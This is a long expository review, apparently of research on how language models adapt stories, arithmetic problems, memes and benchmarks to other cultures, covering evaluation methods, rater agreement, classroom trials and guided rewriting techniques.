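The AmaXhosa insiders agreed with one another about as much as the Luo insiders did, so disagreement among insiders can't explain why the judges did so much worse on the AmaXhosa stories. The judges must have missed something the insiders saw.

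The judges failed in a different way on the Xichangana stories, scoring them 35 to 45 points above the insiders' average of 24.5. The insiders objected, among other things, that the Portuguese was Brazilian in style and that a character wore a hat to a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful there. A judge might rank these stories in roughly the right order and still mislead a publisher by scoring bad ones as fairly good. On the Kikuyu stories, two of the judges were instead too strict, by 14 to 16 points.

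The insiders' comments also show why counting local details doesn't measure fit. The insiders highlighted 9,386 passages that had influenced them and marked 86% as connected to their culture, yet many of the stories disappointed them. One problem, which Ochieng and colleagues call forced insertion, is a correct detail that has no role in the story. In one case, a single Kikuyu name appeared among details from other cultures, and the readers felt the model had thrown it in. Some stories had no mistakes but nothing local either, and an AmaXhosa reader said of one that anybody from any culture could have told it.

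### Marking the errors

An editor can't tell from a single score what to fix. For *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to write error reports instead. Each report locates the cultural errors in a text, rates them as minor (−1) or major (−5) and explains them. The text's score is the sum of these ratings, so a text with one minor and one major error gets −6.

The training data came from nine existing tests of cultural knowledge and values. Leiter and colleagues used the correct answers as examples without errors. For examples with errors, they used the wrong options in multiple-choice questions or had a language model insert mistakes. One such mistake is the claim that Christmas is China's most important family holiday.

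In a test where half the texts had errors, the better version was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It found the errors in 72% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. It also beat GPT-5 on six of the nine sources in samples of 100 texts each. Annotators rated its explanations of the inserted errors 4 out of 5 on average for similarity to the correct explanations. An editor could find such reports useful as a first pass if somebody checks them.

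The method is less suited to detecting shallowness. It might well flag the chicken at the Onam feast, which is a mistake about a custom, but an adaptation can be shallow without containing any mistakes. Babu's DVD shop would presumably get a perfect score. The method's treatment of opinions is also a problem. For questions about values, Leiter and colleagues treated a country's most common answer as the correct one, and they acknowledge that this may overvalue majority views. In one of their examples, a person from Malaysia answers "Not well at all" to a survey question, which counts as an error because the most common answer is "Not too well". A checker trained this way might flag a mother in Kochi who lets her daughter decide alone, although such mothers exist. Writers who revised accordingly could end up with more typical families and more stereotypes.

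### When insiders disagree

Human ratings also have problems. In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, agreement between raters ranged from a kappa of 0.21 for one model's adaptations to 0.59 for another's. The instructions given to raters are probably part of the reason, because the scale mixes how much a model changed with whether it changed enough. In one example from the instructions, the model changes Gretchen, who has 110 gold and silver coins, to Ramesh, and the adaptation gets a 2 because only a name was replaced. In another, the model changes Harry and James, who slept for different lengths of time, to Rohan and Vijay, and the adaptation gets a 5 because nothing else needed adapting. Both scores are defensible, but the reason given for the 5 would also justify a 5 for the coin example.

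All five raters still gave Llama 3.1 8B the highest average score and Llama 3.2 1B the lowest, although the rater from Mumbai had Llama 3.2 3B tied with it for last. Averages over 50 texts can therefore be informative even when the scores for a single text aren't.

The largest set of ratings by native speakers comes from *Be My Cheese?*, a benchmark by the data-labelling company Appen. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 translated five marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers per language rated the translations from 0 to 3. The raters also scored 25 individual phrases in each language. The title refers to the subject line "Will you brie mine?", which models often turned into "be my cheese", losing the pun and the romance. GPT-5 had the highest average for overall quality, at 2.10, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.97.

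| Type of phrase | Average rating (0–3) | Agreement among raters (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Cultural concepts | 2.19 | 0.44 |
| Idioms | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| Puns | 1.45 | 0.31 |

Krippendorff's α, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The high mark for holidays is weak evidence of how models adapt festivals, because the only holidays in the emails were New Year's Eve (twice), Valentine's Day and Labor Day. Most of the rater's work concerned wording, and none of the criteria covers whether the situation in an email would make sense to its readers.

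Agreement was lowest for Hindi and Mandarin (α of about 0.27), which the paper links to differences in how people interpret culture. But a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people hold different views of their culture. The appendix also gives raw agreement, counting near misses as partial agreement, and this was 83% for Hindi and 81% for Mandarin, higher than the 76% for all languages together. Statistics such as α compare disagreement between raters with the overall spread of the scores, so when most phrases get similar marks, even small differences between raters produce a low value. The same thing happened with the Xichangana stories, where insiders agreed that nearly all were bad but differed over how bad.

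Agreement between raters can also depend on the language of the text. Tonga and colleagues had pairs of local raters score stories. The raters agreed closely on stories in the local language, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.9, but their fluency scores for English stories for Egypt had a correlation of zero. Sahoo and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues, collected all their ratings on English texts.

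Some disagreement between raters is real, and averaging hides it. Suppose ten readers in Kochi rate the version in which Lakshmi's father solves the problem of her grandmother's care. Five recognise their own families and give it 5, and the other five find it old-fashioned and give it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a bland version that all ten find acceptable. An editor would want to know which had happened. Singh and colleagues had annotators discuss culture-specific items until they agreed, which gives clear labels but removes minority views. Ochieng and colleagues had people score individually and then discuss in groups, where they could change their interpretations or keep them. This preserves both the disagreement and the reasons for it.

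### Insiders or experts?

The raters in these studies were mostly ordinary members of the culture. Those who assessed the arithmetic problems were research students, and Appen recruited its raters through its own platform for online workers. Such raters can say whether a scene feels right, but they may not know what it replaced. A professional translator could tell that Emily used the round of thanks at Thanksgiving dinner to soften her news, and that the adaptation has lost that effect, but a reader in Kochi who has never seen such a dinner can't easily tell either.

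There is little direct evidence that experts rate more accurately. In the meme study, the strictest of the three raters, a professional translator who had localized memes, gave an average of 3.31 out of 5. The most generous, who had a doctorate in communication studies and cared most about humour, gave 4.42. But a stricter rater isn't necessarily more accurate, and three people are too few to separate the effects of profession and personality. Experts may also notice faults that ordinary readers wouldn't mind.

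Training is a cheaper option. Ochieng and colleagues had their insiders practise on 20 stories for a week and then discuss their disagreements. The trained annotators in *CURE* had an α of 0.65 to 0.79, compared with 0.45 overall in *Be My Cheese?*, although judging an argument about norms against fixed criteria is probably easier than judging a pun. It may be best for insiders to judge whether the adapted scene is believable and for translators to judge what has survived from the original.

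None of these studies directly tested whether a score, a judge or a rater can tell a shallow adaptation from a deep one. Such a test would need pairs of adaptations with the same source, names, foods and festival that differ only in what people do and why. The version with a believable Onam and American parents and the version in which the father finds a companion for the grandmother are close to such a pair. Readers in Kochi would first have to compare the two. If most of them preferred the same version, researchers could check which scores and judges matched that preference. If the readers were evenly split, no single score could represent them.

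## What harm does shallow adaptation do?

A reader in Kochi may laugh at the chicken on the Onam table without being harmed by it. To show that a shallow adaptation did harm, researchers would have to find that people understood less, learned less or acted differently than they would have with a deeper version. Most of the evidence doesn't come from that comparison. Trials with pupils compare adapted problems with unadapted ones, and tests of models involve no readers. Many of the harms researchers mention are therefore plausible but unmeasured. For example, Bhatt and colleagues found "violent" among the words typical of stories for Syria, but didn't test how the stories affected Syrian readers.

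### Do pupils understand or learn less?

Suchdev and Lovato give two reasons why an unfamiliar setting might hold pupils back. Pupils have to picture the situation in a word problem before they can solve it, and picturing an unfamiliar one leaves them less working memory for the mathematics. They may also feel that the problem was written for other children, and psychologists have linked a weak sense of belonging at school to lower motivation and achievement. Both arguments rest on general research about learning. Suchdev and Lovato studied the models' texts but didn't test them on pupils.

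The strongest evidence from pupils comes from Dubbo, a regional centre in Australia. Dobrescu, Holden and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural Context in Standardized Tests*, randomly assigned 1,135 pupils to take either the usual national test or a version adapted to the area by an Aboriginal education organization. In reading, pupils who took the adapted version scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, or about 1.4 more correct answers out of 33. In numeracy it made no reliable difference, and there was weak evidence that some younger pupils skipped more questions.

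This pattern makes sense if pupils can often pick the numbers out of an arithmetic problem without thinking about the story, but can't answer questions on a passage they don't follow. A difference in difficulty might also explain part of the reading gain. An independent check found one local passage too difficult, and rated the two versions about equally hard only after the writers revised it. The pupils reported how much effort they made, but nobody measured the load on their working memory.

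Dobrescu and colleagues calculate that the local test closes half of the reading gap between Indigenous and other pupils. This seems to assume that only Indigenous pupils take it. Other pupils gained almost as much (0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.30). On the usual test, Indigenous pupils averaged 14.2 correct answers and the others 17.2, and one standard deviation was about 5.1 answers, so if everyone took the local test

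gap = (17.2 + 0.24 × 5.1) − (14.2 + 0.30 × 5.1) ≈ 18.4 − 15.7 = 2.7

The gap would shrink from 3.0 answers to 2.7, or by about a tenth.

The trial suggests that an unadapted test can underrate pupils, since taking a local test on one day doesn't teach anyone to read. Dobrescu and colleagues point out that a school might then make these pupils repeat old material when they are ready for new work. The harm here came from a lack of adaptation. Because the trial compared only two versions, it can't show whether local names alone would have been enough.

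In an American trial, the researcher Candace Walkington changed the subject matter of algebra problems to match pupils' interests rather than their culture. She asked 145 ninth-graders about their interests in areas such as sports, music and films, then randomly gave them either standard problems or one of four versions tailored to those interests (Education Week, 2012). Pupils with tailored problems solved them faster and more accurately, especially when they had to turn a story into an equation, and the weakest pupils benefited most. Walkington and Sherman (2012) suggest that personalization helped pupils form a more accurate picture of the situation in each problem. This supports the first of the two arguments, at least for adaptation to interests.

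But cultural familiarity differs from interest, since a pupil can know a festival well and still find it dull. The gains may also be narrower than they seem. *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, which describes a similar experiment with 150 pupils, notes that few studies have found effects on both interest and achievement.

A subject close to pupils' lives can make a problem harder. Muskens, Frankenhuis and Borghans (2024) analysed questions about money, food and social relationships in a mathematics test taken in 58 countries. These topics are more likely to touch on difficulties that poorer pupils face. On average, poorer pupils were 18% less likely to answer these questions correctly than their results on the whole test would predict. Nobody assigned the topics at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways too. Still, if an adapter deepens a problem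 by having a family work out whether it can afford a grandmother's medicine, the problem might distract children whose own families can't afford medicine.

The experiment closest to a shallow adaptation changed only first names. Carnegie Learning, an American educational software company, replaced the names in word problems for seventh-graders with names that were common in each of three school districts but fairly rare nationally. "Helen" became Deisy, Elianna or Zander, depending on the district. One group saw the usual names, another saw the local names, and a third saw the local names with a banner explaining where they came from. The company measured how connected pupils felt to their mathematics class, how long they took to complete the work, how many hints they used and how many errors they made. Its project page describes this design but reports no result, so it provides no evidence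 on whether changing names alone helps.

### Do patients change their behaviour?

In public health, Resnicow and colleagues expected surface changes to help people accept a message and deep changes to make it effective. If they are right, a leaflet adapted only on the surface should be well received but have little effect.

Testing this claim takes at least three groups of patients, who get the same advice unadapted, with surface changes only, or with deeper changes as well. Researchers must measure both attention and behaviour. A trial that compares a fully adapted programme with ordinary care can't separate the effects of the two kinds of change, because the adapted programme usually contains both. Trials that do separate them are hard to find. The maternal nutrition videos had local food and settings but no deeper version, and Ochieng and colleagues asked insiders to score stories about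 diabetes but didn't track what patients ate afterwards. The claim is reasonable, but these studies neither support nor refute it.

A shallowly adapted health text could do harm that one with foreign details would not. Suppose a leaflet for women in Kerala shows local fish and vegetables, and advises the reader to buy less rice. If her mother-in-law does the shopping, she can't follow the advice, and the local pictures may keep health workers from noticing why. This too is an argument that would need to be tested in a trial.

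### Writers who lost the details

The clearest measurements of cultural loss come from a study of writing suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of the participants as they typed. The prompt included the topic but not the writer's country.

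The Indian and American texts were more alike when written with suggestions. Their average similarity in meaning rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. A classifier trained to tell Indian from American writers was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without suggestions and 83.5% on texts written with them. On the emails alone, which contain few dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have given 55%. The suggestions apparently affected how people wrote as well as what they mentioned, although a classifier trained on so few emails gives only a rough figure.

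The greater similarity could come from a shift in either group's writing, so Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who wrote alone. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, though the same 118 people wrote them all, so the results are less certain than the reported *p*-values imply.

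Examples from the texts make the direction of the effect more plausible. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described Malabar-style biryani made with nutmeg, while an aided one praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 aided Indians chose sushi and none of the 24 unaided ones did, but Agarwal and colleagues accept that these numbers are too small to prove much.

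This is almost the reverse of shallow adaptation, such as putting Diwali into an American text. Here the writers usually kept their Indian subject but lost some of what they would have said about it. The people affected were the writers, who could refuse suggestions and accepted only about 12% of them, whereas readers of a finished adaptation can't refuse its changes.

The experiment didn't test editing, but its result may matter more for the editors who correct adaptations. A local editor working on a model's draft is in a similar position to the Indian participants, and might leave in a bland sentence about warmth that she wouldn't have written herself.

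### How researchers localize a test

Researchers also adapt texts to test models. They want to know whether a model that can solve an American arithmetic problem still solves it when the names and objects are Kenyan or Pakistani. *Bridging the Culture Gap* describes one way to produce such problems in 18 languages, most of them African:

1. A language model finds the names of people and organizations and the currencies in an English problem.
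2. A program replaces them with local ones from lists that volunteers compiled.
3. A language model makes the same replacements in an existing translation and adjusts the grammar.
4. A program checks that the old items are gone, the new ones are present and little else has changed. If the text fails, the original translation stays.

In the published example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. In the localized version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings on the same terms. The arithmetic is unchanged, but 100 Kenyan shillings is worth less than one US dollar. Few people would agree on monthly interest for so small a debt, so there is no longer a realistic reason to calculate it.

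This problem still meets the study's standard for success. Annotators labelled a text "Culturally Localized" if the English-centric names, currencies or organizations had changed, and "Not Localized" if they remained. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84. The raters who judged cultural relevance for Sahoo and colleagues agreed much less, presumably because seeing that a name has changed is much easier than deciding whether a text fits. The study left foods and animals unchanged because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context. It also calls for new problems built around each community's activities, which would be a deeper kind of localization.

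In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) adapted 1,198 of the GSM8K problems for Pakistan, Moldova, Somalia, Haiti, Suriname and the Solomon Islands. They replaced foods and 53 other kinds of item, using lists they compiled by hand from the web. In one problem, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars door to door. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of sai bhaji, a Sindhi stew of spinach and lentils, and the pupil has to work out how many sai bhaji are in a box.

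Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, used models to adapt all 1,319 test problems for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa as a whole. They say the changes cover names, scenarios and currencies, but their prompt limited changes to named entities such as people, currencies and units. Three Indian graduate students checked all five versions.

### What happened when only the items changed

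In all three studies, the numbers and the structure of the problems stayed the same. Many models nevertheless made more mistakes.

| Study | Models tested | Change in accuracy on localized problems |
|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | 14, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Falls of 0.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 5.9 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Tomar and colleagues | 6 open models | From a fall of 13 points (Llama 3.1 8B, African version) to a gain of 1.3 (Gemma 3 27B, Chinese version) |
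| *Bridging the Culture Gap* | Open models and GPT-4o mini | Falls of up to 9 points in translated problems, but gains for some models in English |

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest lost very little. Most of the differences Karim and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be due to chance.

Their scoring also makes the falls look larger. Each model tried every problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. If a model is right with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it gets credit with probability *p*³. A fall from 98% to 96% per attempt would then appear as

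0.98³ − 0.96³ = 0.941 − 0.885 = 0.056

or 5.6 points. In practice a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller than this.

It is harder to tell whether culture caused the errors. GSM8K is public, and Karim and colleagues think that models have probably seen it in training. If so, any rewording could lower a score by making a memorized problem less recognizable. They also cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark in which scores varied when researchers changed names and numbers while keeping a Western setting. A fair control would measure how much accuracy falls when Sarah is replaced with Emily. Neither Karim and colleagues nor Tomar and colleagues included one.

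In an example from Tomar and colleagues, Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, and the model has to find the total for four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B correctly answered 36 hours for Jim, but it got the answer wrong for Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin and Ken because it left out that they did this three times a week. Ken was the Japanese version, but it is also an ordinary English name, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain that mistake.

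Some apparent model errors may come from faulty adaptation of the problems. Karim and colleagues report that models often miscalculated when *jija* replaced "wife", and attribute this to trouble with non-Western family structures. But *jija* means a sister's husband, so the replacement changed how the characters were related. A model that stopped treating the two characters as a married couple may have read the problem correctly.

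The researchers also sorted 18,887 wrong answers by type. Most were mistakes in reasoning or calculation, while only 4.5% involved misunderstood relationships and 4.0% involved units or currencies. These figures include errors on the original American problems, so they don't show what caused the extra errors after localization. It is also unclear whether familiarity with a culture helps. Karim and colleagues suggest that Mistral Saba did well on the Pakistani problems because it was trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, but they also list Pakistan among the versions where its score dropped noticeably.

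### The same test in translation

In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) localized a translation test. GPT-5.5 rewrote 200 sentences from FLORES, a widely used collection, for each of 27 combinations of language and place, such as German in Switzerland. A person who had lived in the place and knew both languages then accepted, edited or rejected each rewritten sentence. The researchers had 32 open models translate the original and localized sentences into English, then subtracted each model's BLEU score on the originals from its score on the localized ones.

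Scores fell by an average of 0.49 points out of 100 on the localized sentences, although 18 of the 32 models did slightly better. Two models lost about nine and ten points, and without them the average would be a gain of 0.1. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two were fitted too closely to the original test, but found no direct evidence of memorized sentences. Comparing scores on the original and localized sentences can therefore reveal when a model's usual score is misleading.

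A more interesting comparison keeps the language the same and changes the place.

| Source language | Place described | Average change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 |
| Hindi | India | +1.00 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 |
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models favour American content. A Chinese speaker checked the output of ten models and counted 199 errors in the sentences about the United States, 277 in those about China and 279 in those about the United Kingdom. These counts fit that conclusion, but 54 of the errors for China were failures to spell Chinese names correctly in Latin letters, a task that the American and British sentences didn't require. Names of people, places and organizations account for more than half of all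 the errors, so the test mainly shows which names a model can translate.

The arithmetic tests have the same limit. They can show whether a model copes with unfamiliar names, which matters to a pupil in Lahore who asks for help with her homework, but not whether it knows how people live there. A program that ignored the story and correctly combined the numbers would score the same when the name Mandy was changed to Camari, so it would count as perfectly robust. The danger is that a school sees a high score on a "culturally localized" test and assumes that the model can also write suitable lessons.

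### Is a shallow adaptation better than none?

Readers seldom get to choose between a shallow version and a deep one. Human adaptation is expensive, and for languages such as Ewe or Lingala the realistic alternative to a shallow version is often an unadapted translation about Mandy and her dollars. *Bridging the Culture Gap* defends automatic replacement on these grounds, as a cheap way to produce training data, and recommends human adaptation wherever money allows. A word problem about a slightly odd loan in shillings may well be good enough for practising percentages.

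Item-by-item changes have also become quick to check. The annotators who worked with Chen and colleagues accepted 70% of GPT-5.5's sentences unchanged, edited about 28% and restored the original in under 2%. Checking 200 sentences took them four to twelve hours, or roughly one to four minutes per sentence. These figures suggest that a recent model can supply plausible local names and places for a person to correct, but they don't show that GPT-5.5 could adapt a story, because these were single sentences and the instructions were to keep their structure.

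Pupils seem to want local material too. In Dubbo, the younger pupils rated the idea of local examples in future tests at over 70 out of 100, and the older ones rated it at 66. Agarwal and colleagues also found a benefit alongside the loss. Suggestions cut the Indian participants' writing time by 35%, and some people might accept blander writing to save that time.

A shallow adaptation can be worse than none, especially if it replaces things that didn't need replacing. Children in Pakistan eat chocolate, so a plain translation of the problem about Lisa and Peter would have made sense to them. The localized version makes less sense, because it has two women going from door to door with boxes of stew. In a story, if the only change is that Emily becomes Lakshmi, the reader has to work out why a family in Kochi is behaving in ways that seem odd there.

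## Can models be made to adapt more deeply?

To make such a family believable in Kochi, a model has to find the lines that depend on American assumptions, such as "it's your life", and change them without losing the story. The simplest approach is to give the model more information about the culture. When Tonga and colleagues added linked statements about everyday life to the prompts of Llama models, the models' English stories were rated 1.4 points higher for cultural relevance on average. But a story can gain relevance just by mentioning more local things, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the plot fits the culture better. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, small open models followed unstated norms more often when they could consult notes from earlier simulated conversations. Other researchers have tried to improve the rewriting itself.

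### Rewriting a story's values

In *From We to Me*, Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026) tried to change a story's values directly. Psychologists often place cultures on a scale from individualist, where people put their own goals first, to collectivist, where the group's goals and duties come first. They aimed to move a story along this scale while keeping its message and events.

The method depends on a survey of 20 features of a story, such as its conflicts, relationships and ending. Each feature has one individualist and one collectivist question, making 40 in total. For example, one question is whether the turning points depend on the protagonist's own decisions, and its counterpart is whether they depend on collective decisions or tradition. A language model answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The rewriting then works as follows:

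1. The model answers the survey for a set of stories that already have the target orientation. A program records how common each rating is for each feature.
2. The model rates every passage of the story to be rewritten on the same features.
3. The program works out which few changes would make the story most like the target set. Patil and colleagues call this abduction, because it reasons backwards from the desired result to the changes that would produce it.
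4. A language model rewrites the chosen passages and leaves the rest alone.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to three times and keeps the version with the best median score.

The researchers compared this with a plain request to make the story more individualistic or collectivistic. They used 90 individualist stories and 28 collectivist ones. The individualist stories were mainly American classics and biographies of successful people. The collectivist stories came from African, Asian and Latin American traditions and from Western writing critical of individualism. The table gives the average rise in the survey score over the original story's score.

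| Model | To individualist, plain request | To individualist, guided | To collectivist, plain request | To collectivist, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 97.1% | 75.0% | 95.4% |
| Grok-4 | 61.5% | 94.3% | 86.6% | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 46.5% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.7% | 73.7% |

Guidance helped GPT-4o most, hardly helped Llama 4 in one direction, and made DeepSeek-R1 worse in the other. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. The percentages depend on a story's starting score, since a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% and a rise from 4 to 5 counts as 25%.

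This evaluation's questions are about who decides, who helps and what people owe one another. It can therefore detect changes that a list of foods and festivals would miss, while changing the name Emily to Lakshmi would barely affect the score. But the survey used for scoring was also used to choose the changes and select the best version. The plain request was made without the survey, so the comparison favours the guided method. No human reader rated the results.

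The check on content is weaker still. Patil and colleagues compared the words in the two versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) log [ *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of words in the original that are *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the share in the new version. A divergence of 0 means the shares are identical. GPT-4o's guided stories were about 40% closer to the originals than its plain rewrites when moving towards individualism, and 36% closer in the other direction. But the measure ignores word order, so "Lakshmi forgives her father" and "her father forgives Lakshmi" have a divergence of 0. The guided method also leaves most of the text untouched, which keeps the divergence low even if the method changes the most important event.

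That happened in one of the published examples, an adaptation of Hans Christian Andersen's "The Little Match Girl." In the original, the hungry girl sees a roast goose in the light of a match and later freezes to death alone on New Year's Eve. In the guided version, the goose becomes a vision of a close community, and at the end people form a circle around the girl to keep her warm, and she survives. In the version produced by the plain request, she still dies, but the townspeople gather around her, moved by the sight. Patil and colleagues count the plain version as a failure because it preserves individualism, but it is arguably the better adaptation, since it adds the community and keeps the story's central event.

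The guided changes can also make a text contradict itself. In another story, a spring will not rise for "the feet of a few", but only when everybody digs. The individualist version keeps the line about "the feet of a few", then has the spring rise for "one determined soul".

### Does the scale describe a culture?

The survey doesn't reliably score the researchers' own collectivist stories as collectivist. Based on GPT-4o's answers, 9 of the 28 were already closer to the individualist end and another 6 were neutral, leaving fewer than half as collectivist. A story's origin is therefore a poor guide to its score. The survey may be inaccurate, or stories from societies that value the group may often have independent heroes.

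The reverse inference, from a collectivist score to a particular culture, is even weaker, because the method derives its measure of "collectivist" from stories from three continents combined, and the survey doesn't distinguish Kerala from Ghana or Mexico. Patil and colleagues leave adaptation for a specific cultural audience to future work.

Lakshmi's story shows the problem with making the score the goal. In the deepest version, family obligations shape the plot, but Lakshmi still gets the job she wants, so the story would probably get a middling score. A version in which the whole street meets, decides that she must stay, and celebrates her obedience would score much higher, though few readers in Kochi would recognise it as their own life.

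People within a country also differ too much for one position on the scale to describe them all. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain how people in the United States, Mexico and Chile express emotions, but acknowledges that class, region, indigeneity, generation and migration matter within each country. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) found that the questions people ask often differ from what traditional views of their culture would predict, while models rely on stereotypes. Asking a model to make an Indian story "more collectivist" therefore seems likely to produce a stereotype.

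The survey would be more useful as a set of questions for an editor. An editor who asked whether personal preference or family expectation guides the characters would quickly notice "it's your life". The editor could then ask a cultural insider what this particular mother might say, without assuming that a more collectivist answer is better.

### Planning before rewriting

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TransMeme*, did not try to change values. They divided the adaptation of memes between Chinese and English into separate jobs, each done by a language model:

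- **Understanding:** work out what the joke is, how it works and how much depends on the picture.
- **Planning:** decide whether to translate the text literally, rephrase it slightly or find a counterpart in the target culture.
- **Rewriting:** produce three candidate texts that follow the plan. This model had extra training on people's rankings of translated slang.
- **Revision:** choose a candidate, check it against the original intent, the new audience and the picture, and send it back if it fails.

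Five bilingual raters scored 200 of the resulting memes from 1 to 5. The study compared its method with a single detailed prompt covering the same jobs, the method from the earlier meme study *Beyond Translation*, and a one-step request to an image model.

| Method | Intent | Cultural adaptation | Fit of text and image | Expression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 3.95 | 4.10 | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.12 |
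| Single detailed prompt | 3.39 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 3.10 |
| Earlier study's method | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| One-step request | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.22 |

The differences are unusually large, and the raters didn't know which system had made each meme. The advantage over the detailed prompt is greatest for expression, so some of it comes from better wording and presentation. But the gap on cultural adaptation is almost a full point, which suggests that separate stages help with more than style.

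To test the planning stage, Zheng and colleagues removed it for the 181 of 1,000 memes that had triggered it. A model judge preferred the full system's version of 180 of them. This may exaggerate the benefit, because the later stages expect a plan and may work badly without one. The revision stage had a smaller but clear effect. It sent back 125 memes, mostly because of cultural mismatches or a change in the intended meaning, and the judge preferred the revised version of 105. The judges were from the same Qwen family as the system's models, and in the main ratings a Qwen judge agreed with people less on cultural adaptation than on any other criterion.

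The ratings favor memes that the new audience can understand, which doesn't require deep adaptation. In one example, a red envelope, the traditional Chinese wrapping for a gift of money, became the record of a bank transfer. English speakers will understand the new picture immediately, but it no longer shows the custom. A rater could reasonably give it a high mark for cultural adaptation.

Planning should still help with longer texts. A model adapting Emily's dinner could first note what the round of thanks does for her, then look for something at Onam that serves the same purpose. Checking the finished scene against that note should also work. Length is the difficulty. A rater can take in a meme's one joke at once, but a change to Lakshmi's decision affects every later scene. A system for stories would need to check those effects, which the meme tests never required.

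Failed jokes may be the closest parallel to what goes wrong in stories. The staged system failed to come first for 400 of the 1,000 memes, and Zheng and colleagues attributed 271 of these cases to weak humour and only 21 to missing cultural knowledge. The models could usually interpret the reference but couldn't make the new joke funny. Similarly, a model could describe Onam accurately but write a scene that has lost its tension.

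### A model's draft and a person's corrections

Most projects that need dependable adaptations have people correct a model's draft. For *MET*, Qwen3-32B adapted 345 English moral dilemmas into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The researchers instructed it to replace every named person and institution, change events that were unlikely in the target culture, keep nearly every sentence, and preserve the values on both sides of the dilemma. Preserving the values limits the depth of the adaptation, but the researchers needed this because they were building a test with known answers.

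Native speakers then revised each situation using a checklist:

- **Situation:** Could it happen in your culture? Do the events and the characters' behaviour make sense there?
- **Items:** Do the foods, places, institutions, gestures, idioms and units fit?
- **Facts:** If the text names a well-known person or organization, are the claims about them true?
- **Coherence:** Is the story still logical, and do the reasons still support or oppose the action?

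The last point matters most when an adaptation changes the situation. If a story about racism between Black and white Americans becomes one about discrimination against another minority, an alert system for anti-Black racism has to change too.

The questions about the situation resemble the second reading in the test for shallowness, in which an insider considers what people do and why. But they are easier to satisfy than that reading, because something can be possible in a culture without mattering to its readers. Some mothers in Kochi say "it's your life", so a checker could pass the line without noticing how much it changes the scene.

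Of the 1,725 adapted situations, 218 (about 13%) are missing from the final set, ranging from 15 in Malay to 81 in Chinese. The team discarded situations that were irrelevant to a culture and ones that the model had adapted badly, but didn't count the two separately. The paper also doesn't report how many drafts people edited.

*JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation of a medical test, describes the corrections in more detail. Specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the scoring criteria, returned to the plain translation for 14.5%, and wrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then checked the results and found foreign assumptions in only five criteria. Rejecting an adaptation wasn't always safer, since they flagged 14.1% of the plain translations and 5.0% of the accepted proposals, mostly for problems such as structure, wording or medical accuracy.

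The amount of correction a model's drafts receive can vary a lot. In the translation test by Chen and colleagues, the Filipino annotator changed only 7 of the model's 200 sentences, while the person checking Hindi sentences about Germany edited all but one. Only one person checked each set, so it is hard to tell whether the drafts differed in quality or the checkers differed in their standards.

A low correction rate also isn't evidence of deep adaptation, because a checker who receives a fluent draft will look for mistakes in it and may never consider whether a different plot would have worked better.

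### Deciding first what needs adapting

In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) had people do the cultural adaptation from the start, making Urdu versions of three English tests of whether chatbots are helpful, harmless and honest. Six Pakistani undergraduates, all native speakers of Urdu and English, first sorted the items by majority vote into those that needed only translation, those that needed adaptation, and those too tied to the West to adapt.

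One annotator then rewrote each item that needed adaptation, and another checked that it kept its meaning and suited Pakistan. They also tried to adapt the items in the third group and discarded those they couldn't. After machine translation into Urdu, the annotators corrected the text using the government's official dictionary.

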